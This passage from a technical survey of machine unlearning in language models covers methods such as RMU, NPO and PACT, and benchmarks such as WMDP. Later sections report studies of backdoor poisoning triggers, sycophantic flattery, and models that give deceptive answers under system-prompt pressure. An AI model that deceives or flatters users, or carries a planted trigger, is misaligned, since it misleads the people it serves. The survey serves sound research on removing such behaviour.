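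Others soon found that the unlearned model could still produce facts about Harry Potter. When asked in English, it described him as a British actor, writer and director. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that when asked in Russian, it described him as a fictional character from J.K. Rowling's novels and Severus Snape as a teacher at a school of magic. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) also concludes that removing knowledge of Harry Potter is harder than Eldan and Russinovich reported.

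Fang and colleagues later applied the method to MUSE, in which the starting model has been fine-tuned on the novels. The score for reciting the text fell from 99.6 to 19.0, close to the retrained model's 14.4. The score for answering questions about the story fell only from 58.8 to 51.5, while the retrained model scored 28.9. The method had therefore mostly removed the reciting behaviour but left much of the body of knowledge. On BBC news articles, the score for knowledge of the target articles fell further, from 63.4 to 23.2, but the score for knowledge the model should have kept also fell, from 55.0 to 29.9.

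Eldan and Russinovich warned that other subjects might be harder to unlearn, because the Harry Potter books are full of distinctive names that are easy to find and replace. Non-fiction has fewer such names and conveys ideas that don't depend on any one term. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where the knowledge to be removed is usually scientific.

### WMDP, a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

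Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure hazardous knowledge and to test methods for removing it. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. For each area, academics and technical consultants first described how an attacker might plan and carry out an attack, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know.

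A public test of truly dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms part of it. Li and colleagues place this knowledge between ordinary textbook science, which a model should keep, and the most sensitive details, which they left out. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and outside lawyers helped review the benchmark for compliance with US export controls.

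The test assumes that a model that can't answer these questions can't help with more dangerous ones either. Li and colleagues checked this with 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these was similar to accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. The researchers are more cautious about high scores, because a model may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into a plan.

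Each question has four options, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest score. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so a successful method should bring accuracy down to about 25% and no lower. This format makes grading automatic, but it doesn't show what a model would write in answer to an open question.

The developer trains the model on a forget set rather than on the questions. For biosecurity, this set is a corpus of biomedical research papers from PubMed. For cybersecurity, it consists of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, filtered for relevance. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

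### RMU step by step

RMU stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Ordinary training and gradient ascent both use a loss on the model's output. RMU uses a loss on the hidden states in the middle of the computation, and needs no replacement answers. It works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a layer ℓ, fairly early in the model. For Zephyr-7B, a chat model with about seven billion weights, this is layer 7.
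2. The developer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each dimension of the hidden state and scales the resulting vector to length 1. This vector, *u*, stays the same throughout training.
3. The developer chooses a number *c*, which sets how far along *u* the target lies. For Zephyr-7B, *c* is 6.5.
4. The model reads text from the forget set, and the forget loss measures how far its hidden states at layer ℓ are from the point *c* × *u*.
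5. The model reads text from the retain set, and the retain loss measures how far its hidden states at layer ℓ have moved from those of the original model.
6. Gradient descent changes the weights in layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ to lower the weighted sum of the two losses. Every other layer stays as it was.

If *h*_new(*t*) is the hidden state for token *t* in the model under training, and *h*_old(*t*) is the state in an untouched copy, the losses are

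L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖h_new(t) − c × u‖²

L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The double bars give the length of a vector. Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and *u* is (0.6, 0.8). With *c* at 6.5, the target point is (3.9, 5.2). A token from a virology paper with the state (1, 2) adds 2.9² + 3.2² = 18.65 to the forget loss. Suppose training also shifts a token in an ordinary sentence from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), a squared distance of 0.01. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) set α to 1,200 in their RMU experiments in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. With that α, the small shift adds 12 to the total loss, about two-thirds as much as leaving the virology token where it was.

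The loss depends only on layer ℓ, so training can skip all the later layers, which saves memory. To remove knowledge of both biosecurity and cybersecurity, the developer alternates training steps between the two subjects.

For the retain set, Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also collected harmless text about biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. When the two sets were similar, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to forget.

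### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three models. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, and fluency with MT-Bench, which scores a model's conversation. The table gives each score before and after unlearning.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
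| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU removed about 84% of Zephyr-7B's above-chance accuracy on biosecurity questions and lowered its MMLU score by one point. The cybersecurity result is less impressive than it looks because the model started only 19 points above chance.

Earlier methods did much worse on the same model. The method of Yao and colleagues, designed to stop harmful answers, lowered biosecurity accuracy only to 59.5%, while MMLU fell to 44.7% and MT-Bench to 1.00. Of the three earlier methods, SCRUB lowered biosecurity accuracy the most, to 43.8%, but the resulting model scored 1.43 on MT-Bench, so it could barely hold a conversation. RMU's loss on MMLU was small on average, but large in the subjects closest to the target knowledge, such as virology.

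### Why the effect reaches questions outside the forget set

A knowledge editor is designed to change only answers about the subjects on its list. Covering the 3,260 biosecurity and cybersecurity questions would take thousands of edits, and those questions are only a sample of the two fields.

RMU doesn't need a list, because its forget loss doesn't refer to any fact or answer. It penalises the model for representing text from the papers in its usual way. It can change weights in only three layers, which process every input. Training has to move the states for thousands of different passages to the same point while leaving those for Wikipedia articles in place, so it has to find features that distinguish the two kinds of text. A question about virology shares many of these features with the papers, including their vocabulary, so its states also move towards *c* × *u*. The later layers may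 still contain the answer, but they no longer receive a usable version of the question.

This is also why the developer can't set the scope exactly. The retain set trains the model to keep its behaviour on encyclopedia articles unchanged, but neither set specifies which questions about viruses are dangerous and which are harmless.

The model hadn't seen the questions during unlearning, but they weren't independent of the forget set, because Li and colleagues built the biosecurity corpus from papers that the question writers had used. The 122 withheld questions were written the same way, so the method may still work best on facts the papers mention. Zhu and colleagues' textbooks are better evidence that the effect spreads to other facts, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them without those papers and unlearning with them still lowered biosecurity accuracy.

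### Scaling the target to the layer

RMU's results depend heavily on *c* and on the choice of layer. Dang and colleagues found that a larger *c* lowers WMDP accuracy further and faster but also lowers MMLU accuracy more. With *c* fixed at 6.5 on Zephyr-7B, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not from layer 11 onwards.

They traced this to the length of the hidden states, which grows from layer to layer. In the early layers, the states for forget texts are shorter than the target length of 6.5, and training lengthens them towards it. In later layers, they are already longer than 6.5. Training there hardly changed their length, and the forget loss did not converge.

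Their variant, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed *c* with a multiple of the state's original length, so that the target for a text *x* becomes

β × ‖h_old(x)‖ × u

With β at 5, a state of length 2 gets a target of length 10, and a state of length 20 gets one of length 100. The developer still has to choose β by trial and error, but doesn't have to search for a new *c* at every layer.

At layer 7, Adaptive RMU lowered biosecurity accuracy to 23.7% and cybersecurity accuracy to 26.5%, while RMU in the same study lowered both to 28.8%. Adaptive RMU also removed more general knowledge, leaving MMLU accuracy at 55.0%, compared with 56.8% for RMU. Its advantage was larger at layers 11 to 31, where its biosecurity accuracy was on average 15.6 points lower than RMU's. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) groups RMU, Adaptive RMU and Random Steering Vector as methods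 that unlearn by randomising hidden states.

### Moving away from the original state

KUDA, the method of Fang and colleagues, has no random target. It only asks that the hidden states for forget texts point in a different direction from before. If cos is the cosine of the angle between the new state and the original one, its forget loss is the average over the forget set of

−(2/β) × log σ(β × (1 − cos))

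Here σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + e^−*z*), and β is a setting unrelated to the β in Adaptive RMU. When training starts, the two states are identical, so their cosine is 1. With β at 1, the loss starts at about 1.39 and falls to about 0.63 once the states are at right angles. The retain loss is much like RMU's.

KUDA also filters each update before applying it. Fang and colleagues run the model on retained texts, record the inputs to the matrices they plan to change, and find the directions in which those inputs vary most. They then delete the part of the update that acts in these directions. AlphaEdit protects its sample of keys in a similar way. Because dangerous and harmless texts use many of the same directions, a strict filter would also block much of the forgetting. KUDA therefore allows updates in directions that retained texts use only a little.

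On Zephyr-7B, KUDA and RMU performed about equally well. The difference was larger on two newer models.

| Model | Method | WMDP biosecurity (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 59.6 | 41.9 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 30.0 | 26.3 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUDA | 29.2 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 74.2 | 45.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | RMU | 36.5 | 34.4 | 60.0 |
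| Qwen3 8B | KUDA | 28.4 | 26.2 | 68.9 |

RMU lowered Qwen3's MMLU score by 13 points, but Qwen3 still scored well above chance on WMDP. Fang and colleagues attribute this to differences in Qwen3's architecture, including its larger number of layers.

RMU and KUDA also did better than Eldan and Russinovich's method on the Harry Potter novels in MUSE. RMU lowered the score for questions about the story from 58.8 to 30.9 and KUDA lowered it to 26.7, close to the retrained model's 28.9. But both also lowered the score for questions about material the model should have kept, from 67.0 to 58.4 with RMU and 62.0 with KUDA.

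KUDA's advantage seems to depend on combining its new forget loss with the filter. In a separate comparison on the novels, Fang and colleagues found that the loss without the filter preserved slightly less of the knowledge meant to be kept than RMU did (56.0 against 58.4), for about the same amount of forgetting. Adding the filter raised KUDA's figure to 63.1 but lowered RMU's to 53.6. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also projects updates away from retained knowledge, and reports lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU accuracy than RMU on Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B.

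### Results that depend on tuning

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, replace both of RMU's distances with cosines, arguing that the direction of a hidden state matters more than its length. They found that the best value of α varied widely between models, so they let a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjust it during training.

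Their score multiplies a measure of forgetting by a measure of general knowledge, both corrected for guessing. A model that scores at chance on WMDP and 63% on MMLU would get about 0.51.

| Model | Before unlearning | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
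| Olmo3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

RMU left the score almost unchanged on three of the four models. One of them was Llama 3.1 8B, whose WMDP score Fang and colleagues had reduced nearly to chance with RMU. Both studies used the same method, so the difference most likely comes from the settings. A developer who copies RMU's settings from one model to another may therefore get no unlearning.

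A score of zero implies that general knowledge fell to about the level of guessing. This happened to the cosine variant on Llama and to Adaptive RMU on Mistral. The failure on Llama may have occurred because α multiplies the retain loss, so an algorithm that adjusts α to lower the total loss can simply shrink α without improving the model. On Qwen2.5, no method came close to success.

### Incoherence and ignorance

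On questions about the target, a model treated with RMU tends to produce wrong answers or nonsense. Dang and colleagues offer an explanation based on what the later layers receive. If *g* stands for those layers and *W* for the matrix that turns the final state into scores for each token, the scores after a forget text are roughly

W g(c × u + ε)

where ε is a small error that varies with the input. The text itself appears nowhere else in the formula. If unlearning worked perfectly, ε would be zero and every dangerous question would produce the same scores, as though the model had read a row of identical, meaningless words. The researchers also found that the top token's score was usually lower after RMU, which means that the model committed less strongly to whatever it wrote.

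*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes RMU as flooding the model's internal state with "junk". Removing the junk mostly restored the model's ability to produce coherent text, and also restored a significant part of the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than unlearn it, because it changes only three layers.

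A model that had never been trained on virology would instead understand the wording of the question, and would either say that it didn't know the answer or make a plausible guess. WMDP can't distinguish the two models, because both would choose the right letter about 25% of the time.

If a doctor pasted a paragraph from a virology paper into a prompt and asked for a summary, a model never trained on virology could still produce a reasonable one, because the information is in the prompt. After RMU, the paragraph itself would probably push the hidden states towards the random target, and the model might fail to summarise it. Anyone who tried enough topics could also find out roughly what the developer removed by noting where the model stops making sense.

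In this respect, Eldan and Russinovich's older method better imitates ignorance. It trains the model towards what an uninformed reader would expect next, so the model stays fluent and, for example, names Harry Potter's friends as Sarah and Emily. But a fluent, invented answer about a pathogen could mislead someone who had an honest reason to ask.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish methods that suppress outputs, methods that weaken internal representations, and true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. RMU seems to be of the second kind. They consider true forgetting the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge, but find that none of the method families they review achieves it. Fang and colleagues point out that hazardous knowledge is spread so widely through the training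 data that no retrained model is available for comparison, so nobody can check this standard directly on WMDP.

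## Removing a behaviour

RMU can target virology because texts about virology share features that most other texts lack. A behaviour such as abuse is harder to target because it can appear in a reply on any topic, and the words in an insult also appear in novels and court reports. Developers also usually want the model to keep understanding insults, for instance so that it can moderate comments.

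To test for a behaviour, researchers collect many of the model's replies and measure how often the behaviour appears, usually with a classifier (a model trained to label text). This rate falls whether the model answers civilly, refuses or writes gibberish, so researchers also need to read the replies.

### Ascent on harmful answers

The 2023 method of Yao and colleagues uses undesired examples and ordinary prompts, but no examples of good answers to harmful questions. Each step lowers a weighted sum of three losses:

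L = ε₁ × L_harm + ε₂ × L_mismatch + ε₃ × L_normal

- L_harm is minus the usual loss on the harmful answer, so lowering it is gradient ascent.
- L_mismatch is the usual loss on an unrelated answer to the same harmful prompt. A question about hurting people might get an answer about the capital of France.
- L_normal measures how far the model's predictions on normal prompts have drifted from the original model's.

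The drift penalty is a KL divergence, the sum over possible next tokens of *p* × log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the original model's probability and *q* the new one's. If the original model gave "Paris" 90% and all other tokens, counted as one option, 10%, and the new model gives each 50%, the penalty is about 0.37. It would be zero if nothing had changed. Yao and colleagues found that this penalty protected normal answers better than the usual retain loss.

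They also found that the forget loss was a poor guide to progress. After about 200 batches of plain gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model, the loss on harmful answers had risen to around 60, but the model still gave harmful replies. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when it produced nothing but blank space. The format of the normal prompts also mattered, because if the harmful examples were questions and the normal ones were passages from books, the model could learn to misbehave less on any question, regardless of its content.

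Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 51.5% of harmful prompts outside the forget set before unlearning, 3% after unlearning with all three losses, and 1% after unlearning without the mismatch loss. Most replies after unlearning were blank or nonsensical. Yao and colleagues conclude that the models forgot the concept of harmful behaviour, but a model that only recognised harmful prompts and answered them with nonsense would score just as well.

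Their experiment on false answers illustrates the problem. Using the same method, they lowered Llama 2's rate of false answers to new misleading questions from 45.5% to 8.5%. They explain that the model only had to distinguish the deliberately misleading questions in one dataset from the straightforward ones in another, so it didn't need to learn which answers were false.

### The comparison with human feedback

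Yao and colleagues compared their method with RLHF on OPT-1.3B. Full RLHF fine-tunes the model on good answers, trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores the second model gives to the first model's answers. In the table, variety is the share of distinct tokens in replies to harmful prompts. Quality is a reward model's score for replies to normal prompts, and scores closer to zero are better.

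| Training | Harmful replies to new prompts | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0.80 | −3.60 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 38% | 0.81 | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF | 7.5% | 0.88 | −3.21 |
| Unlearning without the mismatch loss | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| Unlearning with all three losses | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 |
| Unlearning towards a fixed refusal | 3% | 0.82 | −3.26 |

Unlearning took about 2% of the time that RLHF took on the same graphics chip. Yao and colleagues say it also aligned the model better. The version without the mismatch loss did produce harmful output less often than RLHF, but it mostly repeated itself. With all three losses, unlearning roughly tied with RLHF. They ran RLHF with mostly default settings, so it might have done better with tuning.

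In the last row, the sentence "I can't assist it" replaces the unrelated answers. This gave readable replies and a low harmful rate, but it requires supplying one desired answer. The method is also hard to distinguish from ordinary refusal training.

### Negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of an unwanted answer even after the model has stopped giving it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loss whose gradient shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. The loss is adapted from direct preference optimisation (DPO), an alignment method that trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. An unlearning request supplies only the rejected answer, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the term for the preferred answer.

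Let *r* be the probability that the current model gives the unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO loss is the average over the forget set of

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

Here β is a positive setting. At the start *r* is 1, so with β at 0.1 the loss is about 13.9. It can't fall below zero, whereas the loss in gradient ascent can fall forever. The gradient for each example is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

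W = 2r^β / (r^β + 1)

| Probability of the answer, relative to the original (*r*) | *r*^0.1 | Weight *W* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Because *r* refers to the whole answer, it can fall to 10⁻¹⁰ without a large change in any one token. In a 100-token answer, each token has to become only about 21% less likely. At that ratio, NPO's weight is less than a fifth of its original value, while gradient ascent's weight is still 1. As β approaches zero, *W* approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

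Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The difference also appeared in Llama 2 7B on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed the forget quality test while keeping most of the model's utility. With the two losses reweighted, it also passed at 50% and 90%. Gradient ascent improved briefly and then collapsed.

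NPO specifies which answer should become less likely, but not what should replace it. A fluent wrong answer is acceptable when the target is an invented author's birthplace, but when the target is a behaviour, the most likely replacement may be a slightly different version of the same behaviour.

### Subtracting toxicity from the weights

Another way to remove a behaviour is to train the model to show more of it, then reverse the resulting change. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a model on toxic text, recorded how each weight changed, and moved the original weights the opposite way. Eldan and Russinovich later used a similar idea to remove knowledge of Harry Potter, but they reversed the change in the model's predictions rather than in its weights.

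If θ_pre is the original set of weights and θ_toxic the fine-tuned set, the task vector is

τ = θ_toxic − θ_pre

and the less toxic model has the weights θ_pre − λτ, where λ is a positive number chosen by testing. Suppose a model has two weights, (1.0, 2.0), and fine-tuning on toxic text changes them to (1.2, 1.9). The task vector is (0.2, −0.1). With λ at 1, the new weights are (0.8, 2.1).

Ilharco and colleagues used GPT-2 Large and online comments with high toxicity scores. They measured toxicity in 1,000 generated texts, and general language ability by perplexity on Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 16 means the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

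| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Toxicity vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Subtracting the vector worked better than training on civil comments, and subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. Gradient ascent reduced the toxicity rate to zero but left the model useless.

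The result doesn't carry over easily to larger models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain task vectors failed to reduce toxicity effectively in Llama 2 7B without damaging other abilities. Fine-tuning on toxic comments also teaches a model things unrelated to toxicity, such as how to write a comment, and subtracting the vector removes those too. The paper's remedy compares the toxicity vector with those of seven unrelated models, including ones fine-tuned on physics books and Roman novels, and subtracts only the part the toxicity vector doesn't share with them. This reduced toxicity while preserving accuracy on tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

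### A separate objective for toxicity

Atil and colleagues tested whether RMU, a method designed to remove dangerous knowledge, would also reduce toxicity. Their cosine variant of RMU lowered toxicity by only 2 to 3%. A method they then designed for toxicity lowered it by 6 to 24%, depending on the model.

The new method uses probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states. A probe multiplies each coordinate of the state by a weight and adds up the results to predict whether the text is toxic. Its weights therefore form a direction in which toxic and harmless texts differ. Atil and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer they planned to change. If *h*_i is the hidden state at layer *i* for the last token of a toxic text, and *d*_i is the probe's direction there, the forget loss is the average over toxic texts of

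Σᵢ (hᵢ · dᵢ)²

The loss is zero when every state is at right angles to its layer's toxicity direction. For example, in a two-dimensional layer with the toxicity direction (0.6, 0.8), the state (1, 2) has a dot product of 2.2 with that direction, which adds 4.84 to the loss. Moving the state to (−0.32, 0.24) removes the toxic component, so the state adds nothing to the loss. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, a state could lose its component along this one direction and keep nearly everything else, including what the text is about. RMU, by contrast, moves the states for every forget text towards the same random target.

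The toxicity directions varied between layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, most pairs of probes from different layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, although probes from the late layers were more alike. Changing one or two layers barely reduced toxicity, while changing three or more usually worked better. Atil and colleagues chose nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model.

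*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) reports that toxicity is encoded similarly across the layers of GPT-2. That finding is based on which words the vectors in each layer promote, while Atil and colleagues compared the angles between directions. Both findings may be right, because two layers could promote the same insults through vectors that point in different directions.

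For toxicity, Atil and colleagues' combined score becomes

(1 − toxicity) × (MMLU accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

A model with 30% toxicity and 63% on MMLU would score about 0.35.

| Model | Before unlearning | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Toxicity method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

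The toxicity method did best on every model, but the gain was 0.03 or less on three of the four. Llama improved most, even though it was the model that Atil and colleagues' method for removing dangerous knowledge had ruined. A model's response to one kind of unlearning is therefore a poor predictor of its response to another.

The method did not always achieve its training objective. In Olmo3, late-layer states moved further along the toxicity directions during training, and some late layers in Qwen2.5 ended with very high losses. The probes and the classifier that measured toxicity were also built from the same dataset, which may favour this method over the others.

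### Toxic components that stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied the internals of GPT-2 Medium to see how DPO affects toxicity. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Some of these vectors make insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting one of them from the model's final hidden state lowered the average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirmed that they contribute to toxic text.

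The researchers then trained the model with DPO on up to 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. In every set of weights they compared, the cosine similarity between the original and trained versions was above 0.99. Many tiny changes across the layers had shifted the hidden states so that they activated the toxic vectors less.

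Suppose, for example, that an MLP adds a toxic vector multiplied by ReLU(*x* · *k*), where *x* is the hidden state and *k* is a key. If *x* is (0.3, 1) and *k* is (1, 0), the multiplier is 0.3. If earlier layers shift the state by (−0.4, 0), the dot product becomes −0.1 and the multiplier drops to zero. The toxic vector is still in the weights, but this input no longer activates it. Lee and colleagues reversed the effect of DPO by making the vectors easier to activate again.

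Dormant components are a problem for unlearning too, because a method that runs a well-behaved model on ordinary prompts may never activate the parts it needs to change. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) therefore brings the behaviour out first. It trains a small temporary add-on to the weights on the forget set, calculates the unlearning update with the add-on in place, and then discards the add-on. Without this step, the results were less durable, especially for behaviours.

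Sondej and colleagues tested the same methods on knowledge, such as biosecurity, and on behaviours, such as encouraging cruelty to animals. They stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a fixed amount. On Llama 3.1 8B, only their own method removed much biosecurity knowledge within that limit. The animal-abuse behaviour was easier to suppress in this comparison. The older methods did as well as the new one at first, but further training on similar examples completely reversed their effect.

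When removing a behaviour, Sondej and colleagues pair each harmful reply with a harmless one in the retain set, written for the same prompt or a similar context. This suits a behaviour because the two replies share a topic and differ only in conduct. The retain set Li and colleagues used for RMU, by contrast, worked best when it was clearly different from the forget set.

### Poisoned training data

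Unlearning may not remove a behaviour caused by an attacker's poisoned samples, even when the forget set consists entirely of those samples. Yoon and colleagues cite failures found by Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), who tested several types of attack and model architecture. The methods may fail because they lower the probability of the particular responses in the samples, while the attacker wanted to link a trigger to a whole class of responses. If the poisoned samples pair an odd phrase with 50 insults, a model could stop producing those 50 and still respond to the phrase with other insults.

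Unlearning has mixed results in image classifiers as well. *MUBox* (2025) tested it after two attacks, one that gave training images the wrong labels and one that planted a small visual trigger. Success varied widely with the type of attack and its settings. One method preserved the classifier's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when unlearning 5,000.

A developer may find only some of the poisoned samples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that even retraining without those samples then fails, because the new model learns the same trigger from the ones that remain. To remove the behaviour, a method has to generalise from the known samples to the unknown ones. A method also has to do this when the forget set is a handful of reported insults.

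### Sycophancy

Chatbots tend to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, had the models generate their own forget sets to remove this tendency. The researchers added an instruction such as "You are a sycophantic assistant" to 400 prompts and collected the replies. They then paired each reply with the original prompt, without the instruction, as an example of how the model should not respond.

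Many of these replies opened with a phrase like "You are absolutely right!" The opening words dominated the gradient, so a model could lower the loss by dropping the flattery while still agreeing with the user. Ling and colleagues therefore weighted the first token at 0.05, the next 14 at 0.1 each and the rest at 1. In a 100-token reply, this reduces the first 15 tokens' share of the total weight from 15% to under 2%.

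Each prompt in their test gives a user's opinion, followed by a multiple-choice question with no agreed answer. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B chose the answer that matched the user's opinion. The forget set contained questions about language technology and politics, but none about philosophy.

| Method | Language technology | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 77.7% | 94.8% |
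| DPO | 98.4% | 78.4% | 94.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.6% | 65.9% | 77.4% |
| NPO | 64.4% | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| SimNPO | 50.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |
| SimNPO with weighted tokens | 50.4% | 53.4% | 43.2% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 36.5% |

After unlearning, the user's opinion had little effect on Llama's answers, even in philosophy. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. The weighting added less than one point on average, so most of the improvement came from SimNPO and the forget set. Unlearning worked less well on Qwen2.5 7B, where agreement fell from 97.1% to 83.7% in philosophy and from 79.5% to 76.0% in politics.

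An automatic judge also usually preferred the unlearned models' stories to the original models' (88% of the time for Llama). Ling and colleagues say they haven't established that less sycophancy caused the improvement. Their sycophancy test is also limited, because choosing between fixed answers is much simpler than disagreeing with someone in a long conversation.

### Deception that depends on context

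A sycophantic model may agree with a user's wrong answer even though it has learned the right one. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) gives the example of a model that had learned that Concorde was assembled in Filton and restated this in its reasoning, but then agreed with a user's wrong guess because its instructions told it to please the user. Unlearning should remove the link between that kind of pressure and a false answer while leaving the fact in the model.

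Each item in their forget set therefore contains one question in two contexts. In one, the model faces pressure to deceive, usually from its system prompt, the operator's instructions that come before a conversation. In the other, it doesn't. Tang and Khanna keep the item only if the model answers truthfully in the neutral context and deceptively under pressure. They compared three approaches on two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1:

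- NPO lowers the probability of the deceptive answer.
- Distillation trains the model to give its neutral reasoning and answer even when it is under pressure.
- PACT, their own method, does the same but adds a short passage to the reasoning that acknowledges the pressure and declines to follow it. It also trains on harmless tasks that depend on the system prompt.

The table gives results for QwQ first and R1 second.

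| Method | Deceptive answers | Secrets kept, out of 30 | System-prompt instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% / 50.4% | 27 / 28 | 94.2% / 82.4% |
| NPO | 2.5% / 25.0% | 18 / 25 | 96.6% / 82.6% |
| Distillation | 0.7% / 2.5% | 2 / 2 | 74.8% / 54.8% |
| PACT | 1.0% / 2.5% | 28 / 25 | 93.6% / 81.4% |

After unlearning with NPO, a quarter of R1's answers were still deceptive. QwQ's rate was low, but many of its replies dropped only the false claim and kept the flattering tone. One reply included the line "your intuition is *so close* to the truth!" NPO has this weakness because its loss doesn't specify what should replace the unwanted behaviour.

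Distillation removed almost all the deception, but the models began to ignore the system prompt. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. For instance, a model told to keep a surprise party secret might reveal it. QwQ's compliance with an instruction never to use commas fell from 100% to 20%. Standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge did not detect the problem because they contain no system prompt.

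PACT avoided most of this damage, and both of its additions were necessary. Without the harmless tasks, QwQ kept only 9 of the 30 secrets. Without the acknowledgement, its reasoning mentioned the user in only 40% of cases, compared with nearly 100% before training. One remaining side effect was that the models accepted users' correct suggestions much less often on questions they couldn't answer themselves. That may be reasonable, since they couldn't tell a correct suggestion from a false one.

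### Overlap with alignment training

Several of these methods are modified forms of alignment training. NPO is DPO without the preferred answer, and Yao and colleagues' version with a fixed refusal teaches the model to refuse. PACT fine-tunes the model on its own honest answers and has no term that lowers the probability of a deceptive answer. This is much like consistency training, an alignment method that teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a misleading cue. Yoon and colleagues would class most of this work as suppression or refusal.

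The clearest practical difference is that unlearning can start from bad examples alone, which helps a developer who has user reports but no good answers. That advantage shrinks once a model can write its own good answers, as in PACT. The results on deception suggest that a developer who can get good answers should use them.

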